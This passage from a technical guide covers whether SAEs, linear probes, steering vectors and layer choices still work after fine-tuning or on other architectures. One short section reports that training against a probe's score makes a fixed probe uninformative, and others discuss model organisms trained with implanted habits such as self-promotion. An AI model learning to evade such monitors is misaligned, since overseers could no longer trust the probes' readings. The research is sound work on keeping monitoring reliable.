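Loss recovered is almost always high because it compares the SAE with setting the whole layer's activation to zero, which ruins the model's predictions. Zeroing the layer raised the loss by 8.67, so an SAE that raised it by 0.5 would still score 94%. Explained variance can exaggerate the harm an SAE's errors do, because it counts every part of the activation, including parts that later layers may ignore. Replacing the chat model's own SAE with the base SAE raised the unexplained share from 30.8% to 39.1%. This did little harm to the predictions, but the missing part could contain a feature that the team cares about.

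The scores above come from general text. On the chat model's own responses to about 50 instructions, the base SAE recovered 97.4% of the loss, but the loss itself tripled, from 0.16 to 0.49. The chat model's own SAE was only slightly better, at 0.46. The researchers trained both SAEs on general text, so the change in text seems to have mattered more than the change in model.

They also left out the small share of activation vectors that are unusually long, mostly at the marker that opens a text and at line breaks. With these included, the base SAE explained only 32.2% of the chat model's variance, while loss recovered stayed at 98.4%. Training the base SAE for another 5 million tokens on the chat model's activations raised explained variance to 65.4%. A new SAE trained on 800 million tokens reached 69.4%, so the extra training achieved most of that improvement with less than a hundredth of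 the data.

The transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B, where the base SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. The researchers attributed this to the base and chat weights, which differed far more than in other pairs. Comparing the weights is therefore a quick first check, though one failure isn't enough to determine how large a difference is too large.

### The same features on different text

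A good reconstruction does not mean that the features still respond to the same things. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, studied six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on each base model, at about 35%, 55% and 75% of the depth, and changed the text and the model separately:

1. The base model on web text, which is what the SAE was built for.
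2. The base model on chat conversations. The unexplained variance rose by about 5%.
3. The chat model on chat conversations. It rose by another 2% to 3%.

Most of the loss again comes from switching from web text to conversations. A team that compares an old SAE's score on web text with its score on the new model's conversations would blame fine-tuning for a drop that also occurs when the old model is run on conversations. The Qwen2.5 pairs lost very little from changing either the text or the model, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pre-training data.

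They then gave both models identical web text and picked out the tokens whose activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 between the two models. These were 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the depth. For each one, they compared the features that the SAE used for the base model's activation with those it used for the chat model's:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|F_{\text{base}} \cap F_{\text{chat}}|}{|F_{\text{base}} \cup F_{\text{chat}}|}$$

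The overlap ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. The SAE always uses 100 features per token, so the two models shared about 18 to 67 of them. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift. They think fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active and creates few new ones.

Part of this evidence follows from the choice of tokens. If two activations point in clearly different directions, an SAE will tend to describe them with different features, even if both come from the same model. A useful control would be the overlap in features between two base-model activations whose directions differ by the same amount.

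The same problem affects their evidence that the old dictionary captures what is new in the chat model. They divided the SAE's reconstruction error on the chat activation by the squared distance between the two models' activations, and got 0.3 to 0.7. Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.9 have a squared distance of $2 - 2 \times 0.9 = 0.2$, and the two models' activations are farther apart than that on every selected token. An SAE that leaves 15% of the squared length unexplained would therefore score below $0.15 / 0.2 = 0.75$ on all of them.

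A dictionary trained only on the base model can't rule out that fine-tuning created new features, because a new feature would end up in the reconstruction error. Crosscoders have found features in Gemma 2 2B that appear specific to the chat model.

Drift still matters to anyone who reuses feature labels. In a case study on Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues looked for the features that best separated requests the chat model should decline from ordinary ones. Using the same dictionary, they made one list from the base model's activations and another from the chat model's, and only 5 of the top 64 features were on both. Interventions based on the chat model's list changed the chat model's behaviour much more than those based on the base model's. So even a team that keeps its old dictionary should choose the features again on the new model.

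### Old probes after distillation and instruction tuning

A probe might seem more fragile than a dictionary because it depends on a single direction. Tsatsos tested this by training probes for harmful requests on four base models, then applying each probe unchanged to two fine-tuned versions of its base model, one distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and one instruction-tuned by the developer.

The 450 prompts come from XSTest, a test set whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words, for example in a question about how to kill a Python process. Tsatsos averaged the activations of the last eight tokens, always tested on a type of prompt absent from the probe's training data, and chose the layer without using the test prompts.

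He scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For comparison, he trained a new probe on each successor with the same prompts. Rotation is the angle between the base model's and the successor's direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one:

| Base model | Old probe on base | Successor | Rotation | Old probe on successor | New probe on successor |
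|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| | | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| | | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| | | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.942 | 0.958 |
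| | | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The old probes did about as well on the successors as on the base models, and sometimes slightly better. On the successors, a new probe's AUC was 0.006 to 0.033 higher than the old probe's. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC. The direction for harmful requests had not moved unusually far, since distillation also rotated 38 control directions, such as the one for whether a prompt starts with "How", by broadly similar angles.

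Layer depth made little difference to the transfer. The directions rotated at every layer, and a simpler probe based on the two class averages never lost more than 0.030 in AUC when Tsatsos moved it to the successor model. The best layer was much less certain than the transfer. For Llama-3.1-8B, it ranged from layer 12 to layer 23, depending on which prompts he used to choose it.

These results cover two model families and one distillation recipe, and Tsatsos ran the instruction-tuned models without their usual chat format. An old probe may also still work only because the new model hardly differs from the old one. In a preliminary run, versions that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning had activations almost identical to the base models' (cosine similarity of at least 0.9998), so the old probes unsurprisingly still worked on them.

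A probe may also transfer because it responds to the wording of the prompt, which is the same for both models. On XSTest, a classifier given only the text reached an AUC of 0.728, far below the probes. The gap was smaller on OR-Bench, another collection of prompts, where the text classifier reached 0.640 and the base models' probes reached 0.669 to 0.840. Even so, the old probes' AUC on OR-Bench changed by at most 0.053 when Tsatsos applied them to a successor model.

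### Why a rotated probe can rank well and still fail

A calculation shows how a probe can still work after a large rotation. In the earlier example, a company wants to detect complaints among its customer messages. Suppose that ordinary messages score 0 on average and complaints score 6, and that the activations in each group have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The company flags every message that scores above 3.

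Fine-tuning now turns the line from ordinary messages to complaints by 60° and leaves the ordinary messages where they were. The two groups are still 6 apart, but the old probe measures only the part of that distance that lies along its own direction:

$$6 \cos 60^\circ = 3$$

The difference between two random scores, one from each group, has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{3}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.98$$

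where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probe still ranks nearly all complaints above ordinary messages. But complaints now have an average score of 3, exactly at the threshold, so the company misses half of them:

| | Average score of complaints | Threshold | Complaints missed | False alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 6 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.1% | above 0.999 |
| New model, nothing adjusted | 3 | 3 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.98 |
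| New model, new threshold | 3 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0.98 |
| New model, new probe | 6 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.1% | above 0.999 |

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't reveal this failure. Moving the threshold recovers most of the complaints but causes more false alarms. Training a new probe recovers everything, because the groups are as far apart as before.

The same formula gives a prediction for real probes. A new probe on the distilled Llama-3.1-8B has an AUC of 0.930. If the old probe differed from the new one only by a rotation of 35.1°, the old probe's AUC would be about 0.886, but Tsatsos measured 0.897. In all four distilled models, the old probes kept more of the separation between the classes than the formula predicts. Part of the rotation may lie in directions the probe does not use. Tsatsos treats the pattern as exploratory because it rests on four models and did not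 appear consistently in the instruction-tuned versions.

His results on OR-Bench show a real threshold failure. OR-Bench includes 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but that its makers' moderation judged safe. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones, although their AUC had barely changed.

A threshold can also fail when only the data change. Tsatsos set one that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but on the same base models it caught 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. So a team can't carry over a threshold from a public test set either.

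### A case in which the probe did fail

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, report a much larger drop. They fine-tuned chat models on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles, that said the model had some habit, such as promoting itself. They also had linear probes that could distinguish statements about real things from statements about fictional ones. They had fitted these probes on the unmodified models, using unrelated factual statements.

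In Qwen3-14B, the average AUC of these probes fell from 0.84 to 0.65 after training on the documents. In Llama-3.3-70B, it fell only from 0.84 to 0.82. When Nutter and colleagues trained the same habits into the base version of Qwen and added the resulting weight changes to the chat model, the old probes had a higher AUC, 0.75.

A probe may still work despite a lower AUC, because the documents also changed what Qwen3-14B treated as real. In a fill-in test, the probability it gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%. A probe that correctly reads what the model represents as real would then not match labels based on the actual world. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Llama's probes barely lost accuracy even though its answers also changed a good deal. The gap between the probabilities it gave to real and to fictional things being real narrowed from 87 to 50 percentage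 points, compared with 85 to 39 in Qwen.

The amount of training is a poor guide to whether old probes will still work. Distillation on 800,000 examples left Tsatsos's probes nearly intact, while training on a much narrower set of documents seriously damaged the probes in Qwen3-14B.

### Training against the probe's own score

In all of these cases, any harm to the probe was a side effect. If the developer instead uses the probe's score as a training signal, training rewards the model for lowering that score, whether or not its behaviour improves. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that a probe kept fixed during such training soon stops being informative, while a newly fitted one can still detect the property about as well as before. A good score from a probe used in training is therefore not evidence that the training succeeded. The team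 needs a new probe, fitted on the final model with data that training did not use, and a separate test of behaviour.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Researchers often test interpretability tools on model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known habit or false belief. They usually create these models by narrow fine-tuning, or training on a single topic or behaviour. Testing on them can make a tool look more effective than it would be on an ordinary new version of a model.

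Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed why in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They studied 33 such models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each one, they ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at the middle layer, separately for each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( h_{i,j}^{\text{tuned}} - h_{i,j}^{\text{original}} \right)$$

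Here $h_{i,j}$ is the activation at token $j$ of text $i$. They turned the average difference into words, partly with the logit lens and partly by inserting the difference into another prompt and recording what the model predicted next. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the top word was "Culinary", although the web texts were unrelated to baking. Across the models, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words at the best position were relevant to the training data.

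A language model given these words, along with text steered by the differences, identified the general topic or aim of the training for 91% of the models after asking each one five questions. Without the words and steered text, it did so for 39%, even when it could ask 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues think the cause is overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by adding the same "cake" vector to every activation. They tested this by replacing the part of the fine-tuned activation along $\bar{\delta}_j$ with the original model's. This made predictions worse on the training documents in all three models they tried, and better on ordinary text in two of them.

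A constant vector like this can make a probe's threshold wrong without changing its AUC. If it adds 2 to every score in the complaints example, ordinary messages average 2 and complaints average 8. The ranking stays the same, but at a threshold of 3 the share of ordinary messages flagged rises from 0.1% to 16%. The vector is usually easiest to read at the first few tokens, so the shift may differ between short and long messages.

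Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace. Adding unrelated text to the narrow training data also made the traces much weaker, even at one unrelated document for every ten others. With equal amounts of each, the language model could no longer reliably identify the topic. However, the added text also made Llama 3.2 1B learn the false facts less well.

Later results were less regular. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 models from two base models with about a billion parameters each. They used seven methods to train in three habits: false facts about cakes, a preference for Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, then tried to detect the habits with four tools, including the logit lens and steering.

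How easy a habit was to detect depended on the training method, the habit, the base model and how the researchers generated the training data. No ranking of the training methods held in every case. Changing only the order of the training data had little effect, so these differences are not just noise. However, the researchers tested this only for the cake facts.

They also trained more models to imitate the first group's answers. One tool, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, was 41.1% accurate on the original models but only 16.3% accurate on the imitators, even though both groups showed the habits about equally often. So a tool's failure to detect a change is weak evidence that fine-tuning changed nothing.

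Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. With equal amounts, that tool's accuracy fell clearly in two of eight comparisons, rose clearly in two and stayed about the same in four. Szablewski and colleagues note that this differs from the earlier result. The two teams tested different habits, models and tools, so neither result can be assumed to hold generally.

The choice of layer could also matter, but the main results don't show whether it does, because they include only each tool's best score from the two or three layers it read. In the 16-layer OLMo model, for instance, the logit lens used the middle layer and the last two. A team that reads just one layer of its new model may score lower than this.

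### A retest procedure

Suppose the company's complaint detector is a probe at layer 14 of a 32-layer model, and the company also uses some features from an SAE at the same layer. When the next version of the model arrives, the company can take the following steps.

1. **Collect fresh data.** Label about 600 recent messages that played no part in building the tools, 200 for setting the threshold and 400 for the final test. Include ordinary messages that sound like complaints, since Tsatsos's probes did badly on similar cases. Format the messages as the new model receives them in use.
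2. **Run the old and new models on the same messages.** This separates the effect of the new model from that of the new messages. If the old probe has also become worse on the old model, the customers have changed and fine-tuning is not the only cause. If the activations are almost identical in the two models, the test says little about how the probe would cope with a larger update.
3. **Compare the old probe with a refitted one.** The company can run the original training messages through the new model and train a second probe on those activations, which needs no new labels. Use the same settings for both probes and compare them on the same 400 messages. A classifier that sees only the text shows how much either probe adds. Refitting on random subsets of the training messages shows how much of the gap is ordinary variation.
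4. **Check the threshold.** Apply the old threshold first and record missed complaints and false alarms separately. Then choose a new one on the 200 messages and test it on the 400. If 200 of those are ordinary messages and 5% of them cause false alarms, the standard error of that rate is about 1.5 percentage points, so small changes mean little.
5. **Try neighbouring layers.** Fit new probes at layers 12 to 16, choose between them on the 200 messages, and run a full sweep only if all of them do worse than the probe did on the old model. A small lead for layer 15 is no reason to move.
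6. **Test the SAE separately.** Measure unexplained variance for the old model on old text, the old model on new messages, and the new model on new messages. Report the actual rise in loss as well as the share recovered, and show the results with and without unusually long activations. For every feature in use, collect new passages that activate it and check whether the old description still predicts when it is active.
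7. **Repeat the causal check.** If the company steers with the direction or claims that the model uses it, remove or strengthen it in the new model and compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size. Include the refitted direction too. A probe that only sorts messages can do without this step.

The company should decide in advance how large a loss it will accept, for example two more missed complaints per hundred. The results then point to different repairs:

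| Result on the new model | Likely reason | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Old and refitted probes rank equally well, and the error rates are acceptable | Direction and scores have held | Keep the old probe |
| They rank equally well, but the error rates have changed | The scores have shifted or shrunk | Set a new threshold |
| The refitted probe is clearly better | The direction has moved | Use the refitted probe |
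| Both are poor at layer 14, but a new probe works at another layer | The property is now easier to read elsewhere | Choose the layer again |
| Both are poor, and so are new probes at every layer | The property is no longer linearly readable, or the labels don't match what the model represents | Check the labels, and stop using the probe if they are right |

Refitting a probe takes so little compute that an old one that does worse is seldom worth keeping. An SAE takes more compute to train. If its reconstruction has worsened but most of its features still match their descriptions, a few million tokens of further training may be enough, as in Mistral-7B. A new SAE makes sense if that training doesn't close the gap, or if the features in use no longer respond to what their labels describe. The new SAE's features will need new labels, since even a second training run on the same model can produce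 different features.

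## Carrying a layer choice to a different architecture

Fine-tuning leaves a model's layers in place, so a team can retest its layer-14 probe at layer 14. A different model may have 42 layers instead of 32, or a different kind of layer. The common rule is to start at the same relative depth, so layer 16 of 32 becomes layer 21 of 42. This works reasonably well between similar language models, but it fails for several designs.

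### Evidence for using the same relative depth

Wolfram and Schein tested the rule on 24 open language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They compared every layer of one model with every layer of another, using the same neighbour score they had used for the two versions of Gemma. In a grid of the scores, the high values ran along the diagonal. Layers at corresponding depths tended to place the same texts close together, while distant layers of a single model often did not.

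For one text about ice climbing, seven of the ten nearest neighbours among 2,047 other texts were the same at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. At layer 30 of Llama, all ten neighbours were different, and six of them matched those at layer 40 of Gemma.

The second match fits the rule, with relative depths of 0.94 and 0.95. The first does not fit well, with depths of 0.31 and 0.48. The rule would have matched Llama's layer 10 to Gemma's layer 13.

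The statistical test behind the finding is also less exact than it sounds. For models with $n$ and $m$ layers, where $n \geq m$, it counts layer $i$ of the longer model and layer $j$ of the shorter one as corresponding if

$$j \le i \le j + n - m$$

If one model has 32 layers and another has 80, layer 10 of the shorter model corresponds to every layer from 10 to 58 of the longer one. In every pair of models, corresponding layers were more similar on average than other layers, and the largest p-value was about 0.005 after the researchers allowed for the similarity of neighbouring layers. This is strong evidence that the models share an order of processing, but it doesn't show that the best match for a layer is the one at the same relative depth.

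The match can be uneven when the models differ greatly in size. The early layers of Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B corresponded almost one to one, while the middle layers of Llama corresponded to fewer layers in Mistral. Layer 10 of Mistral may therefore match a layer near 10 in Llama, rather than layer 25, which has the same relative depth. Wolfram and Schein suggest that models of any size need a similar number of layers to parse their input. They also report that the best matches were always close to proportional depth, so for an early layer, both the same relative depth and the same layer number are worth trying.

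The pattern also depends on the text. The diagonal disappeared when the text was strings of random characters. Early and late layers in all the models grouped these strings by their last few characters, but the groupings in the middle layers differed. Only a weak diagonal remained when one model was given English passages and the other their German translations.

Csordás and colleagues used a different method on two Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. They trained a linear map $M$ from every layer $m$ of the small model to every layer $l$ of the large one and measured the relative error:

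$$\text{error}(m, l) = \frac{\lVert x_l^{\text{large}} - M x_m^{\text{small}} \rVert_2}{\lVert x_l^{\text{large}} \rVert_2}$$

The error was lowest when the relative depths were about equal. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model spreads much the same computation over more layers. But the overall error can be low even when a property that takes up little of the activation is lost, so a probe for that property may still do badly at the best-matching layer.

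### Moving a probe, dictionary or steering vector

Even if two layers correspond, a probe from one model won't fit the other, because the activations have different lengths and use different directions. Chen and colleagues translate between them with affine maps, which multiply by a matrix and add a constant vector:

$$T_\downarrow(x) = P_\downarrow x + b_\downarrow, \qquad T_\uparrow(x) = P_\uparrow x + b_\uparrow$$

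$T_\downarrow$ turns an activation of the larger model into one of the smaller model, and $T_\uparrow$ does the reverse. The researchers ran both models on the same web text and trained the maps to predict one model's activations from the other's. They added a penalty when mapping an activation to the other model and back did not return the original.

If the small model has a probe with weights $w$ and constant $b$, its score for the large model's activation is

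$$w^\top (P_\downarrow x + b_\downarrow) + b = (P_\downarrow^\top w)^\top x + (w^\top b_\downarrow + b)$$

This is again a linear probe, now with weights $P_\downarrow^\top w$. A steering vector $v$ becomes $P_\uparrow v$, without the constant, because a difference between two activations cancels it. An SAE needs both maps, one before its encoder and one after its decoder:

$$W'_{enc} = W_{enc} P_\downarrow, \qquad W'_{dec} = P_\uparrow W_{dec}$$

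The two bias vectors change accordingly. Without further training, the transferred SAEs were clearly worse than the originals were on their own models:

| Small to large model | Variance unexplained, original SAE | Variance unexplained, transferred SAE | Loss added, original | Loss added, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M to 160M | 17% | 52% | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 11% | 39% | 0.08 | 0.96 |
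| Gemma-2-2B to 9B | 21% | 42% | 0.50 | 0.85 |

One reason is that GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions and GPT-2 medium's have 1,024, so the transferred dictionary can detect and write features in at most 768 of the 1,024 dimensions.

The transferred SAE is more useful as a starting point. On Pythia-160M, training from it took 30% to 50% less compute than training from scratch to explain about 90% of the variance. This figure excludes the compute for training the small model's SAE. Chen and colleagues estimate that a full training run for that SAE takes about two thirds as much compute as one for the larger model's. The method therefore saves compute only if the researcher already has the small SAE or needs it anyway.

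Probes transferred better. On eight classification datasets, a probe trained on Pythia-70M's raw activations was about as accurate on Pythia-160M as one trained on Pythia-160M itself. Probes that used a few transferred SAE features worked on most datasets but did poorly on code and language data until the researchers retrained them.

For steering, they tried to change the language of the model's responses. The table gives the share of Gemma-2-9B's responses to 163 prompts that were in the target language:

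| Target language | Gemma-2-9B's own vector | Vector from Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

An average over languages would hide the failure in Greek. The French result may reflect a badly tuned vector in the large model more than the quality of the transfer. Vectors for languages that are common in web text generally transferred better. Vectors for following formatting instructions did less well, possibly because the maps were not trained on the markers that separate turns in a chat.

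Each pair of models Chen and colleagues tested came from one family and shared a tokenizer, so their study can't show that an affine map would work between, say, a transformer and a Mamba model. It also doesn't test the depth rule, because they chose the matching layer by correlation, and the result only roughly agreed with relative depth.

### Vision transformers and heat maps

The usual reason for computing a heat map at the last convolutional layer does not apply to a vision transformer. A 224 by 224 pixel image split into 16 by 16 pixel patches keeps the same 14 by 14 grid at every layer. Attention can also move information between distant patches from the first layer on, so a late-layer vector at the position of a cat's ear may contain information about a sofa elsewhere in the image.

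Many vision transformers classify an image using only the last layer's output for one extra token, the class token. The layer's outputs for the image patches don't affect the result, so their gradients are exactly zero and Grad-CAM applied to them gives a blank map. The latest place Grad-CAM can work in these models is the input to the last layer's attention step, where information from the patches can still reach the class token.

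Another problem is that in the late layers of some vision transformers, a few patch tokens hold information about the whole image. These tokens often come from patches of plain background and have unusually long vectors. Suppose a patch on a cat gets a Grad-CAM value of 1, and a patch of sky gets 10 because its vector is ten times as long. Grad-CAM maps are usually divided by their maximum, so the cat would appear at a tenth of full brightness and the sky would seem to explain the label.

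Probes carry a similar risk. In Huang and Chang's counting experiment, a probe could still read the count from patches in late layers, but the model's answer no longer depended on it. Before using a heat map, a researcher can plot the length of every patch vector at each layer. If a few background patches have unusually long vectors, an earlier layer is safer. The researcher can then test whether the heat map highlights the right location by covering a highlighted patch in the image and measuring the change in the class score.

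### Normalisation before or after the addition

Transformers rescale their activations to a standard size, but they do so in different places. The original design, post-norm, normalises after adding a layer's contribution. Most current language models use pre-norm, which normalises only what the layer reads:

$$\text{post-norm:} \quad x_l = \mathrm{Norm}(x_{l-1} + f_l(x_{l-1}))$$

$$\text{pre-norm:} \quad x_l = x_{l-1} + f_l(\mathrm{Norm}(x_{l-1}))$$

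Only pre-norm keeps the residual stream as a plain running sum. To see how this affects deep layers, take a stream of length 1 and four layers that each add a vector of length 1, perpendicular to everything already there. In the post-norm model, normalisation returns the stream to length 1 after each layer. If we also scale the pre-norm model's final vector to length 1, we get:

| | Pre-norm | Post-norm |
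|---|---|---|
| Angle by which layer 1 turns the stream | 45° | 45° |
| Angle by which layer 4 turns the stream | 27° | 45° |
| Length of layer 1's addition in the final vector | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Length of layer 4's addition in the final vector | 0.45 | 0.71 |

The residual stream grows with depth in a pre-norm model, so each new layer changes its direction less. With post-norm, every normalisation shrinks what earlier layers added, so the late layers dominate. A pre-norm model could learn to add longer vectors in later layers, but Csordás and colleagues point out that most training penalises large weights, which discourages this. In Llama-3.1-70B, the size of the layers' contributions relative to the stream dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers.

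*Mix-LN* (Li, Yin and Liu, 2024) tested how normalisation affects the importance of each layer in two Llama-style models with 130 million parameters, one post-norm and one pre-norm but otherwise identical. The test removed one layer at a time and measured accuracy on easy science questions. In the post-norm model, removing any one of layers 0 to 7 did little harm, while layers 9 to 11 were critical. In the pre-norm model, most layers after the first could be removed individually with little effect. BERT-large, which uses post-norm, and Llama-2-7B, which uses pre-norm, showed the same contrast, though those two models differ in many other ways.

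A rule such as "late layers are safe to delete" can therefore be right for one model and wrong for another at the same relative depth. Li and colleagues go further and call pre-norm the root cause of weak deep layers. Their controlled evidence comes from small models, and they could not scale the comparison up far because post-norm training failed at 250 million parameters.

That failure probably happens because the training signal travels backwards through every normalisation, and each one divides it by the spread $\sigma$ of the values it rescales. If $\sigma$ is 1.2 and the signal passes through 24 normalisations, only $1.2^{-24}$, or about 1%, of it reaches the first layer, ignoring the effect of the layers themselves.

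Later work supports part of the explanation. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) varies only the number of layers in pre-norm models, from 12 to 32, and reports that the deeper models use their layers less effectively. One proposed remedy divides the normalised input of layer $l$ by $\sqrt{l}$ so that the residual stream grows more slowly. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that this scaling did not discernibly improve the use of later layers, so normalisation may not be the only cause.

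Not all recent models use plain pre-norm. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) lists OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 among those that normalise both before and after each computation. *SiameseNorm* (2026) proposes another combination, and removing layers from a model that uses it raises the loss more than removing layers from a pre-norm model. Before carrying over a claim about which layers matter, a researcher should look up where the new model normalises, then delete one early and one late layer to check whether the claim holds.

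### State-space models

Mamba uses a running state instead of attention, but its layers still add their results to a residual stream, and the model ends with an unembedding. Researchers can therefore train probes and SAEs on Mamba, or apply the logit lens, without changing these methods.

There is some evidence that the order of processing also carries over. Wolfram and Schein included Falcon Mamba 7B among their 24 models and found that the diagonal pattern was significant in all of its comparisons with transformers. They also cite an earlier SAE comparison of Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M in which layers at similar depths were more alike. Skean and colleagues found that Mamba's intermediate layers were better to read from than its last layer.

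The match is loose, however. Falcon Mamba has 64 layers, so in a comparison with a 32-layer transformer, the test pairs the transformer's layer 16 with any Falcon Mamba layer from 16 to 48. Deleting a layer is also a different intervention in each architecture, because a Mamba layer usually mixes information across tokens and transforms each token in a single block, while a transformer layer does this in two separate parts.

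The logit lens and editing methods need certain components in a model, but having those components doesn't guarantee that the methods work. The lens runs on any model with an unembedding, yet it gave poor results even on several transformers. ROME changes a matrix in a feed-forward layer. A standard Mamba block has no separate feed-forward layer, so the researcher has to choose another matrix and show that the edit works there. Methods that block attention from one token to another also need a replacement in Mamba, because its running state blends all earlier tokens. Testing edits at several depths on a few dozen facts, with rephrased questions, is a better guide to which layer to choose than the layer that worked best in GPT.

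### Diffusion language models

An ordinary language model writes one token at a time, while a diffusion language model starts with a sequence of masked or noisy tokens and improves them all together over many steps. The diffusion model reads in both directions, so the last token is no longer the only one whose activation can reflect the whole text. Each layer runs again at every step, so identifying an activation requires the step as well as the layer and token position.

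*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) compared LLaDA-8B, trained as a diffusion model from the start, with the autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B. It measured the cosine similarity between the activations before and after each layer. In LLaDA, the similarity stayed above 0.95 in layers 1 to 13 of 32, so these layers changed the direction of the activations very little. Qwen had no similar run of layers.

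They then skipped the layers with the highest similarity, subject to the rule that no two could be neighbours. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K as a share of the intact model's:

| Layers skipped | LLaDA-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 82% |
| 4 | 94% | 42% |
| 6 | 94% | 6% |

The skipped layers in LLaDA clustered in the first 40% to 60% of the network. The rule against choosing neighbouring layers affects this range because it allows at most seven choices from layers 1 to 13, and any longer list has to include deeper layers.

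Spacing mattered a great deal when Goel and colleagues skipped eight layers. LLaDA kept 94% of its GSM8K performance under the rule against skipping consecutive layers, and 40% without it. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it kept 60% with the rule and 8% without. When they skipped six layers, dropping the rule made no real difference on GSM8K (95% against 94%) but lowered the HumanEval figure from 83% to 70%. Spacing becomes critical only beyond a certain number of skipped layers, and that number cannot be determined from the similarity between neighbouring layers.

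Goel and colleagues attribute the contrast between the models to the diffusion objective. But LLaDA and Qwen also differ in their training data and other details, and LLaDA is the only model in the study that began as a diffusion model. A third model, Dream-7B, started from Qwen2.5's weights and then had diffusion training, yet its similarity profile stayed close to Qwen's. The researchers attribute this to a lasting effect of the starting weights, which is plausible, but the result would also fit if something other than the objective had caused LLaDA's pattern.

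For a converted model such as Dream, the layers chosen in the original model are a reasonable first guess. If a model was trained from scratch, it is better to measure the similarity profile again and to test any group of dispensable layers together at several denoising steps.

### Looped models

A looped model runs the same few layers repeatedly. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes a common structure with a prelude that encodes the input, a loop, and a coda that produces the output. With $p$ layers in the prelude, $k$ in the loop, $d$ repetitions and $c$ in the coda, the model has $p + k + c$ layers of weights but runs

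$$p + kd + c$$

layers of computation. Huginn-3.5B has a prelude of 2, a loop of 4 and a coda of 2. With 16 repetitions, it runs 68 layers using the weights of eight.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, decoded Huginn's activations on 100 arithmetic questions. They compared the logit lens with a coda lens, which sends the activation through the model's two coda layers before applying the unembedding. The results depended on both the position within the loop and the lens:

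| Position in the loop | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | Mostly numbers | General words such as "answer" and "clarification" |
| Block 4 | Unrelated words such as "friendships" | Almost only numbers |

A researcher who used only the logit lens on block 4 would conclude that it contained nothing about the sum. Lu and colleagues suggest that block 4 differs because its output has to serve both the next repetition and the coda.

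Relative depth doesn't show which lens a layer needs. Block 4 in the eighth repetition and block 1 in the ninth are computations 34 and 35 of 68, both at about half depth, but they need different lenses. Relative depth also depends on the total number of repetitions. If the user raises that number to 32, block 4 in the eighth repetition moves to a relative depth of 0.26, although its activation is unchanged. A usable description of the layer has to give the block, the repetition and the total number of repetitions.

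The repetitions in a looped model also may not correspond to reasoning steps. Lu and colleagues found no clear sign that the intermediate result of a two-step sum became prominent before the final answer. Without written reasoning, Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 3.1% with four repetitions to 4.9% with 32, compared with at least 24.9% when it wrote out its steps. In the looped model studied in *Think-at-Hard* (2025), the first repetition predicted over 73% of next tokens correctly, so later repetitions often refined an existing prediction.

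Descriptions of interventions should also state which repetitions they change. Changing the weights of block 2 affects all 16 repetitions, while replacing its output once directly affects only one. Adding a steering vector in every repetition is a much larger change than adding it in one. Huginn's loop also starts from a random vector, so the researcher should repeat any reading with several starting vectors before comparing blocks.

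### Models with several residual streams

Most of the methods in use assume one residual stream. Hyper-connections replace it with several parallel streams. If the rows of $X_l$ are the streams after layer $l$, then

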